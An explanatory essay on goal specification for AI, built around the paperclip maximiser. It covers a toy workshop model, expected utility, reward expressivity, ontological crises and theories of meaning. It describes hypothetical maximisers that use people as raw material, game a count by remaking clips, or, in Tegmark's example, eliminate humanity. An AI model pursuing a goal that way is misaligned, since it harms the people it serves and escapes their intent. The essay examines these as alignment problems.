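# Can an AI's objective be fixed without a full model of the world?

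## What are an objective, a world model and an ontology?

An objective is whatever ranks outcomes for an agent as better or worse. The stock example in writing on artificial intelligence is "maximise paperclips". This instruction leaves open what counts as a paperclip, over what period to count them, and what kind of world they are counted in. It is unclear how much of this somebody has to specify before the instruction has a definite meaning. Perhaps a person who knows what a paperclip is already understands the instruction completely, and needs to know about the rest of the world only to carry it out. Or perhaps nobody can say what a paperclip is without referring to wire, paper and the people who clip paper together, in which case it is hard to see where the description could stop.

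A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

Accounts differ on who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, credits Bostrom's paper. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, attributes the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the Extropians mailing list. According to the entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight compared with, say, curing cancer.

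Bostrom's wording changed over the years. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the goal as "to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone", meaning the region of space and time that the machine's actions could still affect. A paperclip made by somebody else would count towards this total, but not towards the number the machine has manufactured. This difference matters when working out exactly what the machine is supposed to maximise, though it hardly matters for Bostrom's purpose, which was to illustrate how almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

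### A workshop with eight states

Suppose three yes-or-no questions fully describe a workshop: is there wire on the bench, is there a paperclip in the tray, and is the lamp on? The tray holds at most one paperclip. A *state* is a complete set of answers to the three questions, so the workshop has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

The agent is a machine with an arm and a camera. Its *actions*, the things it can do at each step, are these:

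- Fetch: puts wire on the bench if there is none.
- Bend: uses up the wire and leaves a clip in the tray nine times in ten. The tenth time it spoils the wire. With no wire, or with a clip already in the tray, nothing happens.
- Switch: turns the lamp on or off.
- Wait: changes nothing.

An *observation* is what the agent receives from its surroundings. Here it is a picture of the tray, which comes out black when the lamp is off.

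| State | Wire on bench | Clip in tray | Lamp | Picture | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | on | clip | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | off | black | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | on | empty tray | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | off | black | 0 |
| 5 | no | yes | on | clip | 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | off | black | 1 |
| 7 | no | no | on | empty tray | 0 |
| 8 | no | no | off | black | 0 |

A *world model* describes the possible states of an agent's surroundings and predicts how actions change them and what the agent would observe. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that they apply it to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu also stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. For example, a model of the atmosphere built for weather forecasting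 only needs to capture what matters for the forecast.

The workshop is small enough to have a complete world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a format for worlds with finitely many states. Each action has a grid that lists the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state, and one more grid lists the probability of each observation in each state. The workshop needs four 8 × 8 grids and one 3 × 8 grid, which together hold 280 numbers, all but 42 of them zero.

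A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, to probabilities over its next action. The rule may need the history. In the workshop, an empty tray looks the same whether or not there is wire on the bench, so a machine that reacted only to the current picture could not reliably fetch wire before trying to bend it.

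Wire is also the workshop's clearest *latent variable*, a quantity in a world model that the agent infers and never directly observes. The camera never points at the bench. Suppose the machine initially assigns equal probability to wire and no wire. It bends, and the lit tray stays empty. Either there was no wire (probability 0.5) or there was wire and the machine spoiled it (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), so the probability that there had been wire falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The clip is technically latent too, since the machine receives only a picture of the tray. But this camera is always right when the lamp is on, so the difference between the picture and the tray doesn't matter yet.

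An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states that a world model recognises. The workshop's ontology includes wire, a clip and a lamp, but not atoms or half-bent clips. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" as synonyms, but distinguishing them is useful because two models can share an ontology and disagree about probabilities. For example, bending might work nine times in ten in one model and only once in ten in the other. A single agent may also need several levels of description. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that might represent an aeroplane by the shape of its wings when doing aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when doing chemistry.

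The last column of the table is a *utility function*, which expresses an objective by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here U(s) = 1 for each state s with a clip in the tray and U(s) = 0 for the other four. Someone who preferred a dark workshop could keep all 280 numbers of the world model and replace only this column. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, makes the same observation about a self-driving car, which a programmer could set to knock over every stop sign in an area instead of driving safely. However, he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that goals and world models are independent in general.

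A *reward* is also a number, but the agent receives one at each step, and in Zhu's formulation it looks for the policy with the highest expected total. If the machine receives a reward of 1 for every step at which there is a clip in the tray, a clip that stays for ten steps adds 10 to the total. A utility function applied only to the final state gives that clip 1, however long it has been there.

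A *specification* is the text, code, examples or training signal that designers use to state an objective. Designers can fill in the utility column by hand, but de Blanc points out that this works only if the programmer can understand the ontology, which is likely when the programmer designed it and much less likely when the agent learned it from experience. Designers can also write an instruction in English, supply a reward signal, or use value learning, in which the system infers what people want from evidence.

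The objective a finished agent has can differ from the one its designers specified. In Bostrom's story, an AI makes paperclips because its programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had a different failure in mind, in which people give an AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on making paperclips, which looks arbitrary to those people.

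### What a "full" world model might be

A "full model of the world" could mean a list of every possible state (in the workshop, the eight rows of the table), the true probabilities that one state will follow another (the four grids for the actions), or knowledge of the world's current state (the number of the row that holds right now).

The list is short only because the workshop is tiny. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage called a world small if you can always consider the consequences of a choice before you make it, and large if some choices can't be settled until you face them. The universe is large in this sense. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) considered what it would take to score every possible arrangement of its particles, and estimated that there are more than a googolplex of them (a 1 followed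 by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros).

Someone could write down the objective in the table without knowing how often bending works. They needed the eight rows, or at least needed to know which of them have a clip in the tray. The machine uses the probabilities when it chooses an action. Suppose it sees an empty tray, has two steps left, and assigns equal probability to there being wire on the bench or not. If it bends at once, it gets a clip with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and no second action can improve on that in time. If it fetches first and then bends, the probability is 0.9. If bending worked only once in ten tries, the two figures would drop to 0.05 and 0.1, but the utility column would not change. The column also doesn't depend on which row is currently true.

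Bostrom's earlier wording gives the machine a different objective, to *manufacture* clips, which on a natural reading means bringing about clips that would not have been there anyway. Suppose a neighbour is about to drop a clip into any empty tray. The machine bends its wire into a clip first, so the tray has a clip in it and the neighbour goes home. Whether this counts as a success depends on what would have happened if the machine had waited, which even a complete list of states does not specify. Defining this objective therefore requires information from the grids, but it doesn't require knowing which row holds now, since one can work out for each starting row what would count as a contribution.

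The objective "leave the lamp as it is now" ranks the four lit states highest if the lamp is on now and the four dark states highest if it is off. The wire, the clip and how often bending works are irrelevant. The ranking depends only on whether the lamp is actually on, not on whether anyone knows it is. If the lamp is on, the lit states rank highest even for a machine with a broken camera, so the machine has a definite objective even though it cannot tell what it is being asked to do.

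### Meaning, evaluation and stability

The broken camera example shows that whether an objective has a definite *meaning* is a separate question from whether an agent can *evaluate* it, though discussions of paperclip maximisers often confuse the two. An objective has a definite meaning if, for any two outcomes, it ranks one higher or ranks them equally. An agent can evaluate the objective if it can work out that ranking with the information and computing power it has. A third question is *stability under learning*, or whether the objective still ranks outcomes the same way after the agent's world model improves.

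An objective often has a clear meaning even when there isn't enough information to evaluate it. With a dead lamp, the machine cannot distinguish state 2 from state 4, although one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* opens with another example. An AI that is trying to find out what a person wants shows them pictures from two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, and the pictures happen not to show it. The person would much prefer the world without the genocide, but ranks the two about equally because they can't tell from the pictures which one that is.

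Conversely, a machine may be able to compute a score even when the meaning of its order has a gap. An engineer could connect the camera to a program that scores anything in the tray, including a piece of wire bent halfway. The machine could then compute a score whenever there is light. But the score alone doesn't settle whether a half-bent wire counts as a paperclip under the order, and the order may leave that open.

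The half-bent wire is also a problem for stability. Until the machine comes across one, its eight-row table gives it a definite objective, which it can evaluate when the lamp is on. Then it learns that the tray can hold something between a wire and a clip. Its new world model has more than eight states, and the old utility function has no entries for the additional ones. The problem would be worse if an improved model contained no clips at all, only particles and fields. The agent would then be in what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

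Most of the early work started with whether a goal stays stable when an agent's ontology changes. De Blanc asked how an agent could carry a utility function over from one ontology to another, and Tegmark asked whether any goal worth having would remain well defined as an AI came to understand physics better. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, set the exercise of describing an agent that would produce as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He picked diamond because it seemed physically clear what diamond is. Philosophers have been more concerned with what goals mean. Petersen called the goal of maximising paperclips "radically underspecified", and Totschnig went further and held that no goal is completely well defined, because an agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world. Wentworth extended the problem to human values, which he describes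 as a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world.

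## What must be settled before "maximise" has a meaning?

Most of these disputes concern the word "paperclips". The word "maximise" raises separate difficulties, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what a paperclip is and could count paperclips without error.

In decision theory, an agent maximises by choosing the policy with the highest *expected utility*. To calculate this, multiply the utility of each outcome a policy might lead to by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

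EU(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is a policy, o is an outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and P(o | π) is its probability if the agent follows the policy.

Anyone can write this formula down without a particular world in mind, but it doesn't select a policy until somebody supplies the set of policies to choose from, the probabilities and the function U. If U is meant to represent "as many paperclips as possible", its author also has to decide how to measure the quantity of paperclips and over what period.

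### Three plans

Suppose a machine must choose between three plans. Plan A makes 100 clips now, which rust away after a year. Plan B makes 60 clips now, and plan C makes 90 clips in year 5. The clips from plans B and C last beyond year 10. A clip-year is one clip existing for one year.

| Plan | Clips ever made | Clip-years by year 10 | Clips in existence at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **100** | 100 | 0 |
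| B | 60 | **600** | 60 |
| C | 90 | 450 | **90** |

Each column is a reasonable reading of "maximise paperclips", and a different plan is best under each. The machine could know everything about the three plans and still not know which one it has been ordered to carry out.

Changing the period can also change which option wins. If the clips from B and C last long enough, A produces the most clip-years over one year, B over ten years and C over twenty (1,350 clip-years against 1,200 for B). *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, which proposes a design for a general AI system, leaves open whether the length of the planning horizon is central or matters little once it is long enough, but the length is central for this machine.

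Defining a goal also requires deciding when it must hold. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Initial States and Goals*, distinguishes between achievement goals, which must hold in the final state, maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way, and transient goals, which must hold at some point. Plan A meets "have 100 clips" as a transient goal, but no plan meets it as an achievement goal for year 10.

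If the objective counts every clip ever made, the machine can also raise the count by straightening a clip and bending it again. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar loophole for a runner whose only goal is to beat the previous day's time. The runner does best by repeatedly getting slower and then improving.

### Adding uncertainty

Suppose that plan C works only with probability p, and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected number of clips at year 10 is 90p, which exceeds B's 60 only if p > 2/3. As with bending in the workshop, the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on this probability, but the machine needs an estimate of it to choose between B and C. It doesn't need one for the other two columns, because C isn't the best plan there even if it is certain to work.

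The threshold of 2/3 assumes that 90 clips are one and a half times as good as 60, but "as many as possible" implies only that they are better. If utility is the square root of the number of clips, C beats B only if its probability of working is above 0.82. Ranking outcomes is therefore not enough to compare gambles, and designers also have to say how much better one outcome is than another.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which preferences between gambles determine this. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set them out, there are four:

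- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent that meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. For example, if a designer considers a 2/3 chance of 90 clips exactly as good as 60 clips for certain, that judgement fixes one point on the scale. This is why Abel and Ho treat the numbers as syntax and the preferences as their meaning.

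### When there is no maximum

Even with a complete utility function, there may be no best policy. Suppose a machine's stock of wire doubles every year, and the machine can turn the whole stock into clips once, in a year of its choice. Waiting another year always produces more clips, but waiting forever produces none. Every policy has a finite value, but there is always a better one.

Putting a ceiling on utility does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. If making the clips in year n is worth 1 − 1/n and never making them is worth 0, it is always better to wait another year. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. The clip example does not meet this condition. "Make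 the clips in year 1,000" and "never make them" agree for 999 years, but their utilities differ by almost 1.

In other cases the expected utility is infinite. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a problem Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, the player receives 2<sup>n</sup> clips. This has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so each possible value of n adds one clip to the expected number, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum. But the player always wins a finite number of clips, and three times in four wins no more than four. A version that pays one extra clip every time is clearly better, but its expected value is also infinite.

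*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's point that any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, however small, has infinite expected value, just as the game itself does. So a machine that can't completely rule out playing it may have to rate a day of bending wire and a day of doing nothing as equally good.

The problem can arise even if nobody offers the machine a game. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent that assigns some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Its utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions worth more than any given number. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. In the proof, the probabilities can't shrink faster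 than some computable function, but there is a sequence of environments whose utilities exceed every computable function infinitely often. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1.

This theorem applies to a machine that counts the clips it sees through its camera. It doesn't directly apply to one whose objective is the number of clips that exist. De Blanc says that in such cases, whether the expected value is finite will depend on the utility function. So "as many clips as possible" might still have a finite expected value, but somebody would have to show that it does.

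A third difficulty arises if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many clips. Infinity plus a million is still infinity, so, as *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out, no finite difference anyone makes changes the value of such worlds on the simplest way of representing them. Measuring the average number of clips per unit of space doesn't help either, since a million more clips would not change the average.

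*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite quantities. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals the infinite number ω, one more clip makes it ω + 1, which is larger. But hyperreals don't settle every comparison. The sign of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … depends on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals, so Ord treats it as indeterminate.

### Repairs and what they change

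Ord objects that two of the usual repairs, bounded utility and discounting, change how we rank options even when everything is finite. The three plans confirm this.

**Bounded utility.** Let the utility of n clips be n/(n + 100), which rises with n but never reaches 1. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility, including the St Petersburg game. A square root would not have been enough, because a game that pays 4<sup>n</sup> clips would still have infinite expected utility. More clips are still better, but the machine becomes more cautious. Plan C now has to work with probability 0.79, up from 0.67, to beat B at year 10. The effect is stronger with larger numbers. The machine would take a million clips for certain over a 99% chance of any larger number, however large, which is far from what most people would understand by "maximise".

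**Discounting.** Suppose the clips from B and C last forever and the machine counts clip-years without end, so that both totals are infinite. If each year counts for only γ times as much as the year before, with γ less than 1, the totals become 60/(1 − γ) and 90γ<sup>5</sup>/(1 − γ). Plan C has the larger total if γ is above about 0.92, and B does if it is below. A designer who introduced γ only to make the sums finite has also chosen between the plans. Discounting doesn't always make the total finite. If the number of clips doubles every year and γ is 0.9, the total still grows without limit. Discounting also leaves the expected total infinite in a St Petersburg game that pays out immediately.

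A finite horizon rules out endless waiting and endless streams of clips, but a St Petersburg game could still offer an infinite expected number of clips before the deadline. A machine that counts the clips in existence at year 10 also has no reason to prefer clips that last for centuries over clips that crumble the next day.

Suppose we order the machine to have at least 50 clips at year 10, rather than as many as possible. It could follow this order by maximising the probability of having at least 50. This is still maximisation, with a utility of 1 for enough clips and 0 for too few, so raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% would count as an improvement.

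Another way is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The machine can then stop looking once it finds one, although the order no longer determines which acceptable plan to choose. This rule also violates independence. Under it, a plan with a 96% chance ranks above one with a 90% chance, because only the first is acceptable. Suppose the machine tosses a coin before carrying out either plan, with heads delivering 50 clips for certain and tails leaving the plan to run as before. The chances rise to 98% and 95%, so both are acceptable and the preference between them disappears. Ranking plans by expected utility therefore cannot reproduce this rule, whatever the utility function.

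### What a reward can express

The 95% rule sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To express this division, a reward must give every acceptable policy a higher total than every unacceptable one. A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward can express such a division.

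Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a blog post also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the result with a robot that should go all the way around a grid in either direction. On a ring of eight squares, where the robot can step clockwise or counterclockwise from each square, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 policies that depend only on the current square. Two are acceptable: always clockwise and always counterclockwise. If a reward makes both optimal, both steps are optimal on every square, so all 256 policies are optimal, including one that moves back and forth between two squares forever. Allowing one acceptable policy to score slightly lower than the other doesn't help.

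The task becomes expressible if the state also records which way the robot set off. There are now 17 states, one for the start and two for each square. The robot gets −1 for every step against its original direction and 0 for every other step, so a robot that keeps going scores 0 and one that turns back scores less. The ring and the robot's movements are the same as before, and only the description of the state has changed.

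*Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that adds the necessary history to the state, so programmers don't have to work it out by hand. Reward machines also track the agent's history, using a finite number of internal states, though *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that they can't express conditions on an infinite sequence.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. They also found that a task may have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. They conclude that a designer has to know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

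Bowling and colleagues begin instead with preferences between histories, and say explicitly that these goals make no reference to the environment. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which makes utility take this form:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t·h is the history h with the step t added at the front, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to two histories can therefore shrink the difference between their values but can't reverse it. The robot on the ring violates this, because a clockwise step is good after another clockwise step and bad after a counterclockwise one.

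When preferences satisfy all five axioms, the same reward works in every environment with those observations and actions. The designer needs a list of what the agent could observe and do, but doesn't need to know how the environment behaves.

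## Can "paperclip" be defined once and for all?

Even after the designers have decided how to count, over what period, and how to weigh risks, the machine still needs a way to identify which things to count. Petersen lists questions that "maximise paperclips" leaves open. Do staples or C-clamps count? Does a clip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, or too flimsy to use without snapping? Do clips in a computer simulation count? Do ordinary clips count if nobody could ever use them, because the machine is turning all the paper and all the people into more clips?

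A maximiser has to answer these questions about what counts as a paperclip, although people who buy paperclips rarely do. It looks for the things that count and take the fewest resources to make, and these are often borderline cases.

| Does this count? | If so, the machine can | If not, the machine has to |
|---|---|---|
| A staple | make staples, which take much less wire | make clips, perhaps from melted staples |
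| A clip too flimsy to use | halve the thickness of the wire and get four times as many clips | use wire that can grip |
| A 20-nanometre clip | make over 10<sup>18</sup> clips from the metal in one ordinary clip | make clips of a normal size |
| A simulated clip | build computers and fill them with simulated clips | make physical clips |
| A clip nobody could ever use | use up all the paper and all the people | keep some of both |

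The figure for tiny clips comes from scaling down an ordinary clip. An ordinary clip is about 33 millimetres long, 1.65 million times as long as a tiny one, so it contains about 4.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> times as much metal. The wire in the tiny clip would be two or three atoms thick.

Whether a C-clamp counts as a paperclip hardly affects what a maximiser would do. A clamp contains enough metal for many clips, so the machine would melt it down either way. The answers about staples, thickness, size and simulation do change what the machine makes, but under any of them it has a reason to take all the material it can reach. Only the requirement that somebody could use the clips gives it a reason to leave people alive. Petersen thinks this requirement would make the machine considerably less threatening.

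### Something for holding paper

We could define a paperclip by its function, as a thing for holding sheets of paper together. This rules out clips that are too small or too weak, but it includes staples unless we add that the fastener must come off without leaving holes. The definition also depends on what counts as paper, how thick paper is and how strong fingers are.

Whether the definition protects anyone depends on how we read "for holding paper". It might mean that the object would hold paper if someone used it that way. A clip on a lifeless planet meets this condition, just as salt in a dry jar is still soluble, so the machine could use everyone as raw material and still achieve its objective.

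The definition might instead require a real chance that somebody will use the clip. To apply this test, the machine must predict how many people and how much paper there will be, and what those people are likely to do. But it doesn't have to preserve the world as we know it. If one clerk with one stack of paper could use any of the clips, keeping one clerk may be enough. If every clip needs two sheets of its own, the machine must also make paper.

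Under a third definition, an object is a paperclip only if somebody made it to hold paper. The machine's products might then not be paperclips, because it makes them to raise a count.

### Alloy, shape and tolerance

At the end of the paper, Petersen considers defining a paperclip without reference to its function. Perhaps designers could precisely specify its alloy, shape and size, and how far each may vary, without mentioning how to make one. If a machine could become superintelligent while pursuing such a simple goal, Petersen concludes, "we would still be in serious trouble."

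Suppose the specification calls for a particular steel, wire 1 millimetre thick, three bends, and a length between 32 and 34 millimetres. This excludes staples, clamps, tiny or flimsy clips, and simulated clips, which contain no steel, but it includes clips that nobody will ever use. It therefore settles all of Petersen's questions without referring to paper or people, which is why it is dangerous. It also excludes the brass and plastic clips in many people's drawers, so it precisely defines something slightly different from a paperclip.

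Even this definition depends on more than the clip itself. A solid block of the same steel contains many overlapping clip-shaped regions. If they all count as paperclips, the machine can cast a single block instead of bending wire. To prevent this, the designers have to add that the steel must end where the clip ends, which is a fact about the clip's surroundings.

Totschnig objects more generally that technical terms can be more precise than everyday words but can't be completely and permanently unambiguous, because we define them using other terms, and those using still others. His example is the metre. Since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so to know what a metre is, we also need to know what light, a vacuum and a second are. The whole network of terms rests on scientific theories. If these turn out to be wrong or confused, Totschnig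 says, we will have to reinterpret a goal stated in their terms, or abandon it as meaningless.

The term "metre" depends on theory, but it doesn't become useless when the theory changes. Its definition is likely to change again soon, because it uses the second, which is due to be redefined. The current definition of the second dates from 1967 and relies on caesium atoms. *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (Ruher, 2026) reports that optical clocks are now up to 100 times as precise as caesium clocks and that metrologists want a new definition by 2030. They first have to agree on which definition they prefer, according to the abstract of a conference talk in *Special Session*.

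Redefining the second will make no practical difference to a paperclip. The best caesium clocks are accurate to about one part in 10<sup>16</sup>. If the new second agrees with the old one to within that margin, the specified length of a 33-millimetre clip will change by less than 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, under a hundredth of the width of a proton. A maximiser has a reason to make its clips as short as the specification allows, so in principle a change this small could disqualify some of them. But the maximiser could avoid this by making each clip one atom longer.

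### When nothing fits the word

Totschnig's other examples are more worrying. He asks what we would do with a goal stated in terms of aether, phlogiston (a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off) or vital force. We could read the goal as its writers understood it, but then nobody could achieve it. We could instead read it as they would have understood it with our knowledge, but then we would have to work out what they would have wanted. Totschnig compares this to the long-running debate about how to interpret a political constitution.

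Tegmark gives a similar example in which programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal we state in terms of our current understanding, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

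The AI's goal may still be defined. If "soul" has a clear meaning but nothing fits it, the number of souls in heaven is zero whatever the AI does, so its objective ranks all outcomes equally. In practice, an AI that gave souls even a one-in-a-billion chance of existing might go on filling churches, because nothing else it did could affect its expected score. The goal is undefined only if "soul" never had a clear meaning apart from the mistaken theory.

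When physicists redefine the metre, a ruler is still about as long as we thought it was, so an order to cut a wire to 10 centimetres can still be followed. If we give up the theory of souls, nothing comparable remains for an order about souls to refer to. Phlogiston is somewhere in between. An order to stop phlogiston escaping from a warehouse rests on a false theory, but a guard who prevents fires there has arguably followed the order. A term that depends on a theory is therefore open to revision, but it becomes useless only if the better theory has nothing that can take over its role. Even when the better theory has a replacement, people may disagree about what it is.

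### Would physical quantities be safer?

Tegmark concludes that among the goals we can currently program, only those "expressed in terms of physical quantities alone" are guaranteed to remain well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. His examples include particle arrangements, energy and entropy. Leaving quantum effects aside, he says a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. He adds that physics may not have a well-defined end of time, and that if the particles reached the arrangement earlier, it typically wouldn't last.

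Totschnig argues that such a goal is impossible even in principle, because there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and points in time. But his argument shows only that our ways of identifying particles could change, not that they are too ambiguous to use now.

Tegmark's guarantee is also too strong. He describes the laws of physics as "still not fully known", and quantum effects are hard to leave aside, because in standard quantum mechanics particles don't generally have exact positions. The most fundamental terms may be the most likely to be revised, since physicists have changed their account of particles far more since 1900 than anyone has changed their account of wire.

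A goal can also be well defined without picking out a single arrangement of particles. The workshop's utility function ranks all eight states, but the ranking doesn't depend on the wire or the lamp. Similarly, a rule can rank every arrangement of particles regardless of most of the differences between them.

Tegmark's list of quantities that seem rigorously definable includes the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. If we can define a bacterium by its arrangement of particles, we can presumably define a steel clip the same way, which would support Petersen's suggestion. But bacteria have boundary cases too, such as a dead cell or one halfway through dividing. Tegmark's main worry, though, is that none of the goals we can define this way seem desirable. Humans are probably not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an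 AI pursuing such a goal could do better by eliminating us.

### Open texture

Even if our theories never changed, a definition could fail to cover a case that nobody had thought of. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this problem *open texture* in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's past use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of an animal next door that looks and behaves like a cat. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and our past use of "cat" doesn't settle which.

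Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which we can remedy with more accurate rules. "Paperclip" is vague about whether half-bent wire counts, and designers could fix that by requiring each bend to be within five degrees of its final angle. Open texture would remain, because they can't write a rule for a possibility they haven't imagined. Waismann thought even "gold" had open texture. A substance could look like gold and pass every chemical test for it but give off a new kind of radiation, and it would be unclear whether to call it gold. The same could happen with the steel in the specification.

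Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture often appears when an assumption we took for granted fails. In an example they take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. When technology separated the two roles, there was no answer to which woman was the "real" mother. Speakers have also always been able to assume that a world with paperclips has paper and people, and Petersen's last question is hard because that assumption fails.

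The word "mother" remained useful despite all this. Shapiro and Roberts describe how a community of speakers can decide the new cases, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture usually remains, but people can deal with it when it causes trouble. A machine with a fixed definition has nobody to settle new cases for it, and a powerful maximiser is likely to meet them because it transforms the world on a scale that no speaker had to consider.

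A definition can therefore be complete for a given list of possibilities, such as the workshop's eight states, but designers can't rule out that a possibility missing from the list will raise a doubt.

### "Things like this"

Designers could scan a paperclip instead of describing one and order the machine to maximise things like it, but the scan would not define "paperclip" until somebody said which similarities matter. No two objects are alike in every respect, so Petersen asks in what way the things should be like the sample. They could resemble it in their history, for example, or in the dust particles on their surface.

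One influential view in the philosophy of language is that the world helps determine what a word refers to. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argues that we use "gold" as a term for a certain kind of thing, not as shorthand for a list of properties. If we discovered that gold was really blue and only looked yellow because the air around gold mines caused an optical illusion, newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Conversely, fool's gold looks like gold to the untrained eye but is a different substance. In Kripke's view, people could use the word "gold" for the real substance long before anybody knew that its atomic number was 79.

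Kripke makes a related point about the metre. Someone who defines a metre as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment can still say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. This makes sense because the definition uses the stick only to pick out a length. It *fixes the reference* of "metre" without giving its meaning, so "one metre" is not a synonym for "however long this stick is". This helps explain how scientists can replace the stick with a better standard and still talk about the same length.

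Putnam (1973) made a similar argument with a planet called Twin Earth. Its lakes and rain are made of a liquid that is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures but has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing there, and would correct themselves when they discovered the difference. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could be in the same state of mind, as far as anything inside their heads goes, and still mean different liquids by the word (*Putnam*, University of Washington course notes).

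If this is right, a word can have a definite meaning before anyone can evaluate it. A king in the year 1000 who ordered as much gold as possible wanted the element with atomic number 79, even if his advisers could have mistaken something else for it. Chemists later found a better test for gold, but that didn't change what he had ordered. It also follows that two machines with identical programs and world models could have different objectives, if one learned the word "water" on Earth and the other on Twin Earth.

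This view is a serious reply to Totschnig, because a change in our theory of gold need not change what "gold" refers to. But several of its limits matter for paperclips.

An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so pointing at one doesn't settle which kind you are naming. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, because the question is what we are naming the animal *as*. Our scanned clip is likewise a piece of steel, a bent wire, a fastener and an office supply, and the machine would do very different things depending on which of these it took "like this" to mean.

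One solution is to add a description, such as "that kind of fastener". But Reinikainen (2024) objects in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* that the words in the description must also get their reference from somewhere. Reinikainen proposes that a word attaches to whatever property explains most of the features the speaker can perceive. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and cuteness better than being a mammal does, so someone who points at the animal and says "cat" names cats rather than mammals in general.

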